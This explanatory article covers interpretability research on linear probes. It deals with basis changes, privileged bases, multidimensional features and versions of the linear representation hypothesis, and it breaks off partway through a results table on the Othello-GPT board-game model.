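# What a failed linear probe means: basis mismatch, multidimensional features and nonlinear encoding

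## What a linear probe tests, and what a change of axes can do to it

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from a neural network's internal activations. The variable might be the tense of a verb, the sentiment of a review or the state of a square on a game board. When the probe predicts the variable well on fresh inputs, a weighted sum of the activations can extract it. Researchers like linear probes because they are weak. As Lee and Kondor (2026) note in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a linear probe is hard to confuse with a large network that solves the task on its own.

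A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the activations may lack the variable or may encode it in a form that the probe could not detect.

### Activation vectors, probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, the numbers that one layer produces at one position in the input form the activation vector, written h below. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, researchers usually probe the residual stream. This running sum starts as a vector that represents the input token (a word or part of a word), and every later component adds its output to it.

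A linear probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. This gives the score wᵀh + b, where w is the list of weights. For a yes-or-no variable, the sign of the score is the prediction. For several classes, the probe has one set of weights per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Each w is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

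A nonlinear probe can compute more than weighted sums. It is usually a small network with one hidden layer, which multiplies h by a matrix, replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU), then multiplies by a second matrix. The ReLU lets the probe compute conditions such as "both or neither", which no weighted sum can express.

Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses the information the probe decodes. To test that, researchers intervene on the activation vector while the network runs, for instance by adding a multiple of the probe's direction w, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

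*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes superposition as storing more features than the activation vector has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions are only nearly at right angles to one another. This works when few features are active at once, because the interference between them then stays small. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) separated such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as sums of directions from a large dictionary. A penalty during training pushes the network to use only a few of those directions for any one input.

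### The puzzle

Sometimes a linear probe for a variable fails but a nonlinear probe succeeds, and the network's behavior suggests that it represents the variable. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes for whether each square is black, white or empty level off at 75% accuracy, while nonlinear probes exceed 98%. Guessing the most likely state of each square gives 62%.

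Results of this kind have three main explanations. The network may encode the variable linearly, but in different coordinates or under a different description than the researcher assumed. This is called basis mismatch, and it occurred with Othello-GPT. The feature may instead need several dimensions, as when a language model arranges the days of the week in a circle. Or the encoding may be nonlinear, so that no linear subspace isolates the variable, as in the "onion" codes of some recurrent networks.

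A fourth possibility, worth checking before the others, is that the information is absent or the researcher trained the linear probe badly. The nonlinear probe's success does not rule this out, because a strong enough probe can compute a variable from other information in the activations even if the network never computed it.

### Why the choice of axes makes no difference to a full linear probe

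Rotating the axes of the activation space, or stretching some of them, gives the same vector new numbers. This change alone cannot make a linear probe fail if the probe can freely use the whole vector. For such a probe, the first explanation, basis mismatch, therefore cannot be only a matter of coordinates.

Write the change of axes as h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, meaning that a second matrix A⁻¹ undoes its effect. (A rotation is the special case that keeps all lengths and angles.) Suppose a probe with weights w and constant b works on h. For h′, choose the weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and leave b alone. Then

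w′ᵀh′ + b = wᵀA⁻¹Ah + b = wᵀh + b.

The two matrices cancel, so every input gets the same score as before. Conversely, any probe w′ in the new coordinates can be converted to the old ones with w = Aᵀw′. Both sets of coordinates therefore allow the same predictions and have the same lowest achievable error. If the origin also moves, so that h′ = Ah + c, only the constant has to change, to b − w′ᵀc.

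*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) states this result for the minimum loss of a linear probe on a network's last layer. Lee and Kondor work out which other probe families share the property. If a family is a finite-dimensional linear space of functions and stays the same under every change of axes and origin, it consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree, which is one for linear probes.

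The one-hidden-layer probe is also unaffected, because its first matrix can absorb A⁻¹ in the same way. Changing the axes therefore doesn't affect either probe's best score, so it can't create a gap between them.

This argument requires A to be invertible. A researcher who keeps only some neurons, or only the directions in which the activations vary most, discards part of the vector and may lose the information about the variable. Lee and Kondor give a synthetic example in which they transfer probes between two artificial representations. With 56 irrelevant dimensions in the data, keeping the highest-variance directions reduced balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) to 0.573, while keeping the directions that the probes used gave 0.991.

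### An example with two neurons

Suppose a layer of two neurons encodes a variable that is either +1 or −1. Neuron 1 outputs the variable plus t, an unrelated quantity that is −3, −1, 1 or 3 equally often. Neuron 2 outputs the variable minus t.

| t | Class +1: neurons 1 and 2 | Sum | Class −1: neurons 1 and 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 and 4 | 2 | −4 and 2 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 and 2 | 2 | −2 and 0 | −2 |
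| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 and −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 and −2 | 2 | 2 and −4 | −2 |

Neuron 1 ranges from −2 to 4 in one class and from −4 to 2 in the other. The best cut-off on neuron 1 classifies five of the eight cases correctly, compared with four by guessing, and neuron 2 does no better. But the two neurons' values always add up to 2 in one class and −2 in the other, so the feature lies along the diagonal, and a linear probe with weights (1, 1) makes no errors.

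Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the first new coordinate the sum of the two neurons divided by √2. That coordinate alone is enough to tell the classes apart. The formula for w′ turns the weights (1, 1) into (√2, 0), and the scores are still 2 and −2.

So a rotation can hide a feature from a test of single neurons, but not from a well-trained linear probe on the whole vector. Single-neuron tests have this kind of problem in real networks. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

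### Where the axes matter after all

The proof concerns the best linear probe that exists. Training has to find it, and the axes can affect whether it does.

A change of axes can affect a probe through a penalty on its weights (regularization), which researchers often add to keep the probe from fitting noise. The L2 penalty is based on the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) shows that learning with it is invariant to every rotation. Rescaling an axis can change the L2 penalty. If one axis shrinks a hundredfold, the probe needs a weight a hundred times as large on that axis, which makes the penalty on that weight ten thousand times as large. The L1 penalty, based on the sum of the absolute weights, stays the same when the axes are reordered, but a rotation can change it. For example, a probe with a weight of 1 on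 a single neuron and 0 elsewhere has an L1 penalty of 1. If a rotation spreads that weight evenly over 512 coordinates, the penalty rises to √512, or about 22.6.

The L1 penalty favors single neurons, which can help when there is little data. Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* showed that logistic regression with an L1 penalty needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. With a small sample, such a probe can find a feature that lies on a few neurons, but it may miss the same feature after a rotation. According to *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), a learner that treats all rotations alike cannot find features on a few axes efficiently, because it would have to find every rotated version of them just as efficiently.

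With no more examples than dimensions, a linear probe can generally fit any labels, so its training accuracy is uninformative. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same limit applies when comparing networks. A similarity measure that is unaffected by any invertible change of axes gives the same value for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as the dataset has examples. The paper also notes that training by gradient descent fits the high-variance directions first. If the researcher stops training early, the probe may miss a feature on a low-variance direction, and stretching the axes changes which directions have low variance.

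In the linear case, rotating the axes makes no difference to plain gradient descent, but it does affect Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the step for each weight separately. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a random rotation changed the matrix that Adam learned on a recovery task by about a third of its size, while the result of gradient descent stayed the same to within rounding error. Adam's new solution was about as good, with an average difference in recovery of −0.008 ± 0.017 over twelve instances. If a linear probe has a single best solution and is trained until it converges, rotation should not affect which solution it reaches.

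Probes fail most drastically when they are carried over from another layer or model, because their weights still refer to the old axes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, that differed in their random starting weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the explained variance rose to within 0.025 of its value on the original copy. This is one independent researcher's work on small models, and McCann says the result has yet to be tested on models with ten billion parameters or more. But the pattern matches the algebra, which predicts that a good probe can look worthless if w is not replaced with w′.

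None of this should be a problem for a researcher who trains a new probe to convergence on the vector in question, with plenty of examples and a light L2 penalty.

### Privileged bases

Whether it makes sense to inspect single neurons depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues call a basis (a set of axes) privileged when something about the architecture makes its axes special, usually an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, as in the two-neuron example, the same vector becomes (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0). Because rotating first changes the result, the network's own axes are not interchangeable with others.

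When the next operation is only a matrix multiplication, no axis is special. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix M and the following weights by M⁻¹, the network computes exactly what it did before. This is the cancellation from the proof, with the next layer in place of the probe. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that if representations are rotation invariant, a single neuron carries no significant information. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and they often don't.

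Researchers usually hold that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because every component reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this property in a method for compressing language models, rotating the stream in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged. Not every invertible matrix can replace the rotation, because transformers also divide the stream by its overall size (RMSNorm), and stretching the stream would change that size. An older variant, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but an equivalent network can move the subtraction into the neighboring weights.

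Trained models do not quite fit the theory that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its stream. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should have spread over many coordinates. Removing the axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm did not eliminate the extreme values. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, which is evidence against rounding error as the cause. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. With one shared rotation, the extreme values persisted in the axes in which the layers computed.

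That left Adam as the most likely cause, though the authors said they had not proved it. A follow-up on a 12-million-parameter model, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found no privileged basis after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. The evidence for Adam is decent but comes from small models. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes other things that can tie the stream to particular axes, such as separate normalization gains for each coordinate.

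"No privileged basis" is a claim about what the architecture can compute, but training may still favor some axes. The best result a full linear probe can reach is the same either way.

### Change of axes and change of variable

Basis mismatch covers two easily confused situations. In a change of axes, the network encodes the target variable along a direction that is not one of the axes the researcher tested, as in the two-neuron example. A linear probe on the whole vector can still recover the variable. In a change of variable, the network encodes a different but related variable, from which the target must be computed. If that computation is more than a weighted sum, the linear probe can fail however well the researcher trains it.

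Suppose a network encodes two variables a and b, each +1 or −1, along two separate directions, and a researcher probes for whether they are equal. Any linear score has the form αa + βb + γ. It should be positive when both variables are +1 and when both are −1. Those two scores sum to 2γ, so γ must be positive. The score should be negative in the two unequal cases, which also sum to 2γ, so γ must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, and rotating the axes doesn't help, because the score is still linear in a and b after a rotation. The product ab distinguishes the cases, since it is 1 when the variables agree and −1 when they differ.

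Lee and Kondor tested this case with a and b embedded at random in 64 dimensions. The linear probe stayed at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.501, while a probe that could also use products of coordinates reached 1.000. They found a milder version in language, where whether a verb agrees with its subject in number depends on the product of two number features, one at each word. On Pythia models of three sizes, they compared two ways of combining the scores of simple linear probes at the two words. They measured AUROC, which is the chance that a true case scores higher than a false one and is 0.5 for guessing. On the largest model, with 410 million parameters, a weighted sum of the scores reached 0.755, and a version with a single product term reached 0.955. The weighted sum was still well above chance, so a change of variable need not reduce a linear probe to guessing.

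Some changes of variable don't affect whether a linear probe succeeds. If a network encodes temperature linearly in Celsius, a linear probe for Fahrenheit will also succeed, because Fahrenheit is a multiple of Celsius plus a constant. But a linear probe for whether the temperature is far from 20 degrees, in either direction, will do badly on the same vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) notes that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features".

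## The weak and strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis

How surprising a failed linear probe is depends on how linear the researcher expected the network to be. Many researchers start from the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), the claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* popularized the hypothesis in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The phrase covers several claims, and a failed probe is evidence against only some of them.

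### Four claims under one name

1. One-dimensionality: each feature is a single number, which the network stores along one direction.
2. Additivity: when several features are present, the network adds their vectors, and a more intense feature has a longer vector.
3. Linear readability: a linear probe can recover each feature from the activation vector, up to some noise.
4. Full decomposition: the whole activation vector is a sum of the network's features, each multiplied by its own direction.

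*Toy Models of Superposition* combines several of these in one formula. If two features have values x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, the network represents them together as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) state the LRH as a form of full decomposition, in which each concept has a vector and the network's state is the sum of the vectors of the concepts it encodes.

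Additivity concerns the vector that a network adds when a feature is present, while linear readability concerns the weights that a probe needs to measure that feature, and these two vectors can differ. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". A probe that uses the "cat" vector (1, 0) as its weights responds to both features. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it measures "cat" without interference, even though its weights point 45 degrees away from the "cat" vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the same two features to make this point. A probe's weights have to be nearly at right angles to the vectors of the other features, but those vectors can be close to each other.

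The two vectors also behave differently when the axes change. Under h′ = Ah, a probe's weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw, while an added vector v becomes Av. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the LRH is a family of hypotheses about different mathematical objects. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) had given one definition that corresponds to probing and another that corresponds to steering (changing a model's output by adding a vector), and had found a way of measuring angles that unifies them. But as Lee and colleagues point out, this result covers only the model's last layer.

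Linear probes can fail even when a network satisfies full decomposition. Garg and colleagues asked how many neurons a layer needs to store m features if at most k of them are active at once. On the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough with a nonlinear decoder that finds the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the activation vector. Linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons needed for nonlinear decoding, but comes close to quadrupling it for linear probes. If a layer's size lies between the two limits, it could store every feature as a direction, yet linear probes could still fail on some inputs. These results are for the worst case, where the probe must be accurate for every combination of k active features, so average accuracy may be much better.

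One-dimensionality and linear readability together also don't imply full decomposition. Suppose a language model stores a thousand animals in a space of 50 dimensions, where each axis is an attribute such as size, furriness or tail length. Each animal is a direction that combines these attributes in its own proportions. When the text is about an elephant, the activation vector h is the elephant vector. Projecting h onto the elephant direction shows that the animal is an elephant, because two random directions in 50 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√50, or 0.14. Projecting h onto the size axis gives the animal's size. So all 1,050 features (1,000 animals and 50 attributes) are single numbers that a linear probe can read.

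But the elephant feature and the 50 attribute features can't all be terms of one sum. The elephant direction times its value already equals h, and so does the sum of the attribute directions times their values. Adding all the terms gives 2h. Halving every coefficient would correct the total, but the coefficients would no longer match the values that later layers use.

If we treat only the attributes as features, and an elephant as a combination of them, the part of the model that stores facts about elephants is hard to describe, because it reads a single direction but would appear to have 50 inputs. If we treat only the animals as features, a part that reads size appears to have a thousand inputs. The example is hypothetical, but it matters for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the activation vector as one sum and would give a convoluted picture of at least one of these parts.

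### Why additivity matters more than one-dimensionality

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, later said that its definition of linear representation had mixed up two claims. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he proposed calling a representation linear if it meets two conditions. "Composition as addition" means the network represents several features together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. Neither condition requires a feature to be one-dimensional.

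Suppose a network represents the wind as a point in a plane, with the wind's direction as the angle and its strength as the distance from the origin. All the points for a north-east wind, from calm to storm, lie on what Olah calls a ray, a half-line from the origin. Moving along the ray changes only the wind's strength, so each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature "locked on" to one meaning, in this case a wind direction. The feature as a whole is two-dimensional and contains infinitely many rays, none of them special.

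This is why a linear probe can often succeed on a multidimensional feature. A single fixed property, such as whether the wind is from the north-east, still has a direction. A probe for eight compass points can use one set of weights along each of the eight rays. Each point's score is then the wind's strength times the cosine of the angle between the wind and that point's ray, so the right point scores highest at any wind strength.

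Olah considers additivity the deeper property, because most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. It's easy to see why from what happens when a later layer multiplies the activation vector by a matrix M:

M(x₁W₁ + x₂W₂) = x₁MW₁ + x₂MW₂.

The matrix acts on each term separately, so a researcher can study its effect on one feature without knowing which others are present. This also holds when each term is a vector in a plane. If features did not combine by addition, this method would not work, and Olah thinks researchers would have to reconsider basic matters such as how to interpret a network's weights.

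He also considered making linear readability a third condition, but was not confident it belongs in the definition. For well-separated one-dimensional features, linear readability follows from the other two conditions. When a feature's values form a continuous curve, neighboring values have nearly parallel vectors, so a probe for one value also responds to those next to it.

### Some features or all features

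The terms "weak" and "strong" come from Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are represented as directions; in the strong version, all or the vast majority are. Smith thought considerable evidence supported the weak version but that the strong version was much more speculative.

Later papers that argue against the strong version don't all dispute the same claim. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe the strong version as the claim that networks learn only linear encodings, so a researcher needs nothing else for a full mechanistic analysis. Like Olah, they leave one-dimensionality out of the claim. Their counterexample is a small recurrent network that stores tokens at different scales,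 so the tokens don't occupy separate linear subspaces.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) divide the LRH into two claims, that all representations in pretrained large language models lie along one-dimensional lines and that a model's state is a sparse sum of these representations. They dispute only the first, with examples such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. Their revised hypothesis keeps the sum but lets each term lie in a subspace of several dimensions. The circle is therefore a counterexample to the strong version if "direction" means a single line, but not to the version that Csordás and colleagues attack.

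| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| One-dimensionality | A feature needs two or more dimensions, and no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts or parts that never occur together. |
| Additivity | The vector for a feature changes depending on which other features are present, or making it longer changes its meaning instead of its intensity. |
| Linear readability | The network uses a feature that no linear probe on the whole vector can predict to the required accuracy. |
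| Full decomposition | The features that later layers read, each multiplied by its direction, do not add up to the activation vector. |
| Weak version, "some" | None, once researchers have confirmed a single linear feature. |
| Weak version, "many" | The number of linear features falls below a threshold that the researcher set in advance. |
| Strong version, "all" | The network uses one feature that does not lie along a direction. |
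| Strong version, "the vast majority" | A large share of features are not linear, in a sample that the researcher chose without linear tools. |
| Strong version of Csordás and colleagues | The network uses a feature that no linear subspace isolates. |
| First part of the LRH in Engels and colleagues | A language model has one irreducible multidimensional feature. |

The table shows why arguments about the LRH so often remain unresolved. A single counterexample refutes the claim that all features are linear but hardly affects the claim that the vast majority are. The weak version is even harder to refute. Lee and colleagues note that its defenders can always reply that a nonlinear feature was not one of the "some" they meant. Lee and colleagues also point out that researchers keep replacing the models they study, so a result for one model may not hold for the next.

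### From the weak version to the strong one

Smith doubts that many researchers would defend the strong version outright, but argues that some research plans depend on it, such as listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. The argument for the strong version is roughly that researchers have found linear features in a wide range of networks, and that a network can use only what it encodes linearly because every later layer reads the activation vector through a matrix multiplication.

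Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists linear representations of the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, and truthfulness. Some of the evidence is causal. For example, when researchers increased the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, the model's output shifted towards the bridge.

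But these findings come from linear probes, steering vectors and standard sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find linear structure, so we can't infer from them how many nonlinear features were missed. Csordás and colleagues observe that causal studies typically intervene only on linear representations. In the survey's classification, by far the largest group of papers assumes the LRH to justify a linear method. Unless those papers also try nonlinear methods, they can't show that a linear one was the right choice.

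Linear tools also fail on some features similar to ones they handle well. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" in one test, but fewer than 30% in a larger one. The survey also describes work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who tested whether a linear map could take a subject, such as a country, to a related object, such as its capital. The map worked for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training data. It failed for those that appear together less often, such as companies and their chief executives, although earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of relation well.

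The second premise comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. A typical layer applies a linear function and then a nonlinearity, so a neuron can respond to a linear feature in a single step, but not to a nonlinear one. Garg and colleagues give some support for this. They prove that adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe, which turns it into something like a neuron, does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store.

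However, a layer has many neurons, and together they can compute things that a single neuron cannot. No linear probe can detect whether the variables a and b from the earlier example are equal, but two neurons can compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b), which add up to 2 if the variables are equal and 0 if they differ. A single hidden layer, such as the feed-forward part of a transformer block, applies a nonlinearity after its first matrix multiplication, so it can detect this equality from an activation vector where a linear probe is at chance. Attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer, multiplies one linear function of the activations by another, so it can also respond to products of features.

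A defender of the strong version can reply that the network encodes a and b linearly and computes their equality only when needed, so equality is not yet a feature at that layer. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) similarly proposes that networks represent basic features linearly and derive higher-order properties from them through nonlinear steps. This claim is narrower than the strong version, and testing it requires a way to decide which features are basic before checking which are linear. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any counterexample by redefining which features are basic.

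Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. If linear features are easy to read, training would tend to favor them, but a network may still use another code when it is too small to fit them or when another code suits the task better. This fits the results of Csordás and colleagues, who found a linear subspace for each position in their larger networks but not in their smallest.

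*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong claim is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but that some features are close enough to linear for linear methods to be useful. Its strong claim is more demanding than Smith's because it also requires the directions to be universal, scalable and disentangled. The verdict still seems right for Smith's version if that version covers every feature and requires each to have a single direction. If it covers only "the vast majority" of features, testing it would require an unbiased sample of features, which nobody has.

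### Reasons to expect linear codes

The best argument for the hypothesis is its successful predictions. It correctly suggested that Othello-GPT had a linear code even though the first linear probes had failed. Together with superposition, it also implied that a sparse autoencoder should be able to find interpretable directions inside language models, and researchers then found large numbers of them.

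There are also mathematical accounts of why training should lead to linear codes. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from a simplified model of language in which yes-or-no concepts determine the next token. The text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some concepts, such as royalty, and leaves gender open. The language model assigns a vector f(d) to each context d and a vector g to each possible next token. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(f(d)ᵀg). For two tokens that differ only in gender, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is

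ln [p(king | d) / p(queen | d)] = f(d)ᵀ(g(king) − g(queen)).

Everything else in the formula for the probabilities cancels. Now suppose that, in all contexts that leave gender open, this value depends only on gender and not on the other concepts. It must then be the same for "man" and "woman", which gives

f(d)ᵀ[(g(king) − g(queen)) − (g(man) − g(woman))] = 0

for every such context. The two differences can be unequal only in directions at right angles to all of these context vectors. Apart from those directions, they are the same vector, and this vector is a direction for gender.

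The assumption about the ratio holds if the concepts are independent, but the paper acknowledges that it is strict for real language. A second result does not need this assumption. If gradient descent minimizes a simplified loss while the context vectors stay fixed, the differences for one concept gradually come to point in the same direction. In simulations, linear representations emerged even when the relationships between concepts were randomly generated, and some of the theory's predictions held in Meta's language model LLaMA-2.

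This is decent support for the weak version, but the theory assumes binary concepts, so it does not explain how a network should represent a variable with seven values in a cycle. It also describes only the last layer, whose output the model multiplies directly by the token vectors. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and that the reported nonlinear ones were most often in the last layer. The theory therefore covers the layer where the experimental evidence for linearity is weakest, which the survey lists as an open problem.

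*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) develops a separate theory of how and when linear structure forms during training, and how strong it is, in networks of any depth. It proves that, in extremely wide networks, linear structure is weaker after a nonlinearity than just before it. Removing nonlinearities also helped linear probes generalize in DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, a language model. The paper does not settle what share of features is encoded linearly. When a probe fails, its results suggest checking the activations on the other side of the nonlinearity.

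### Smith's case against the strong version

Smith warns against treating the features researchers have found as typical of everything in a network. He also argues that a network may represent something without a vector for it. He takes this idea from philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a cell in a spreadsheet, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system is disposed to behave.

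Smith's example is a chess player. A player, human or machine, may have an internal picture of the board, but it still has to choose a move on that board. If using each piece of knowledge required consulting another explicit representation, the chain would never end, so at some point the system must act in the right way without consulting one. A network may therefore follow the rule for how knights move through the combined effect of many weights, without any direction that represents the rule.

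The argument is persuasive against the idea that a complete list of features would fully describe a network. It is weaker against the LRH as a claim about activations, because a defender can accept that the weights contain rules and still hold that every variable in the activation vector is represented linearly. The argument also implies that a network can behave as if it used a variable that none of its activation vectors contains, in which case a probe that fails to find the variable is correct.

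Smith also separates the strong LRH from the assumption that every direction has a meaning people can understand. A network might store a counter for an internal loop along one direction, which would fit the strong version. But the counter would correspond to nothing in the input or output, and a researcher would probably not think to train a probe for it. Conversely, a direction people can understand may not be one of the network's own features. If a network represents three colors and three shapes, a sparse autoencoder with too many directions might learn the nine combinations instead of the six features. Smith, who works on sparse autoencoders, thinks they can be useful even if the strong version is false, but that they probably need the weak one to be true.

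### A version that a failed probe can refute

Lee and colleagues propose replacing general statements about "features" with a claim about one feature at a time. The researcher first specifies the model, layer, feature, input distribution, error measure and tolerance ε. The network represents the feature linearly if, for some matrix W and constant b, Wh + b predicts the feature from the layer's activations h with an average error of at most ε. For a classifier with a tolerance of 5%, this means an accuracy of at least 95%.

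A separate condition is that the network uses the representation. To test this, the researcher specifies an intervention and checks whether the output changes as it would if the feature had a different value.

The survey describes two recent tests that use statistics instead of a fixed tolerance. Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the linear fit between embeddings and attributes such as gender, age and occupation with the fit after shuffling the pairs. Reizinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether linear decoders could predict attributes such as an object's size or position from two image models better than chance. Both found linear structure, which supports linear readability for the attributes they tested, but only weakly, because a probe for a variable encoded nonlinearly can also beat chance if that variable correlates with one encoded linearly.

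The new definition makes linear readability easy to refute, but it is less general. It doesn't predict which features will pass the test, and Lee and colleagues say that no theory yet explains why a feature is linear in one setting but not in another. The definition also doesn't test full decomposition, since every feature on a list could be linearly readable even if their vectors don't add up to h. The result still depends on how the researcher describes the feature.

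## A linear code under another description: Othello-GPT

The linear probes on Othello-GPT failed because they were trained to label pieces as black or white, while the network encodes the board linearly in different terms. For several months, though, the evidence seemed to favor a nonlinear code.

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own color. The trapped discs change color. The disc on a given square can therefore change color many times during a game, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board.

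### A code that looked nonlinear

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers on 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained it to predict the next move from only the sequence of squares on which the players had put their discs, without giving it the rules, the board or the colors. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. Memorized games can't explain this, because a copy trained on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on unseen games.

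To find out whether the network tracks the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4% on the trained network and 26.7% on a network with random weights, so training the network had made little difference to the linear probe's accuracy. The best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the random one. If the nonlinear probe were computing the board itself from traces of the raw moves, it should have done much better on the random network too.

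Li and colleagues then used the nonlinear probe to edit the network's representation of the board. They picked a square and adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent until the probe reported a different state for it, repeating this at several successive layers. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions and counted wrong and missing moves. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average with the edit was 0.06.

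So the network used something that the nonlinear probe had found but the linear probe had missed. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### From black and white to mine and yours

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, March 2023) describes about 20 hours of work on the same network. Nanda expected networks to store simple features as directions, and thought the nonlinear probe might be computing the board from such features. But he saw the successful edits as moderate evidence against this.

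His first clue came from comparing two games that differed only in the last move, which made a certain square legal in one game and illegal in the other. He copied activations from the first game into the second, one neuron at a time. Copying a single neuron in layer 5 restored 75% of the difference in the network's score for that square.

This neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was next to move, and to the opposite colors when white was. From the perspective of the player to move, both patterns are an opponent's disc on D1 and one's own disc on E2. In Nanda's numbering, those two squares lie on a diagonal with C0, so the neuron detects that a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1.

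Nanda guessed that the linear probes had failed because the code depends on whose turn it is. He trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move, both with the labels black, white and empty. Each was almost perfectly accurate, and the two probes' directions for color were nearly negatives of each other. Each probe worked fairly well on the other's positions if he swapped its black and white answers, though less well in the corners.

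The network therefore encodes whether a disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). This suits its task, because it predicts moves for both sides. Swapping the color of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's, so with this encoding the same weights can find the legal moves on every turn.

### Testing the new labels

Nanda and colleagues then trained a single linear probe on all turns with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the comparison on an Othello network they had trained themselves. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer.

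| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | not tested |
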